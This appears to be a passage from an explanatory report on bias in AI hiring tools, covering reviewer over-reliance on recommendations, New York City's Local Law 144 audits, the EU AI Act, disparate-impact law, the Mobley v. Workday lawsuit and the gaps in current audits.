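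The recommendations were easy to follow because the four qualified candidates were about equal, so participants lost nothing by using them to break the tie. The experiment doesn't show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate, and professional recruiters with more time might behave differently. But a small bias in a tool matters most in close decisions, and in these the participants' choices mostly reproduced it.

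In a Brookings commentary, the researchers argue that rules relying on human review are inadequate for this reason. An employer can check its own reviewers by hiding the recommendations for a random sample of applications. If reviewers choose differently when they can't see the recommendations, the tool is influencing them. The employer can then compare how each group of applicants does with and without the tool.

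### New York City's Local Law 144

In 2021, New York City passed the first law aimed specifically at hiring algorithms. Local Law 144 covers tools that substantially assist or replace decisions about hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must test the tool no more than a year before the employer uses it, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's example calculation appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers. Under that method, the building-supplies company could report a ratio of 1.00.

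*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that violations can cost up to $1,500 a day, but the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so an employer with no audit may still be using AI.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems for recruitment as high-risk by default, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Both suppliers and the employers that use these systems have duties under the Act. Suppliers must manage risks, examine their data for bias and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act mentions the danger that those people will rely too much on the system's output, which is what Wilson and colleagues observed. The Act does not set a four-fifths threshold.

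The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Employers should check the current official text, because articles written before the summer of 2026 often give only the original date.

### Unequal outcomes without intent

US federal law has long allowed claims against a hiring practice that disadvantages a protected group, even if the employer didn't intend it. An employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it. The applicant can still win by showing that another method would serve the employer equally well and disadvantage the group less.

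Supporters of this rule argue that intent is very hard to prove, especially when software makes the recommendation. Opponents argue that the rule pushes employers to balance their hiring by race to avoid lawsuits. President Trump sided with the opponents in Executive Order 14281 of 2025, which told federal agencies to give cases under the rule low priority. The order didn't repeal the law, so applicants can still sue, but they can count less on the EEOC to sue for them.

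### Mobley v. Workday

The main American lawsuit about AI hiring tools is against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools blocked him from over 100 jobs before employers considered him, as Hale (2026) reported in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*.

In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The case includes claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). The ruling lets claims continue but doesn't establish that they are true, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

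The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. The court provisionally allowed a collective age claim in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. The plaintiffs also want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed those classes and asked the court to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

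Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age collective. It adds that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer chooses whether and how to use them. These are arguments against pooling results, whereas pooled results made pymetrics look fair. Pooling can therefore help or hurt a vendor, which is another reason to ask for results by employer and position.

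### What an audit leaves out

A Local Law 144 audit requires very few of the tests that reveal how a language model treats applicants. The auditor doesn't have to swap names on identical résumés, reverse the order of applicants, repeat a request, check for preferences missing from the model's explanations, or test whether the tool recognises the better-qualified applicant. The federal rules come closer to requiring that last test, because an employer whose tool has an adverse impact may have to show that the tool's criteria are related to the job.

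The audit of pymetrics didn't measure outcomes by age, disability, religion or national origin, and the law didn't require it to. An employer that relied on such an audit would have no information about the penalties for older and disabled applicants that researchers have found in language models.

An audit also goes out of date when the employer changes the model, prompt or cutoff, because earlier records describe the old version. The employer should therefore rerun its matched résumés after any such change, as it would after a repair. Outsiders can run some of these tests too. In July 2026, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* reported that the group had submitted identical CVs to recruitment platforms and received different scores from the same algorithm. An employer's records would be unlikely to reveal this, because real applicants rarely submit the same CV twice for the same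 job.
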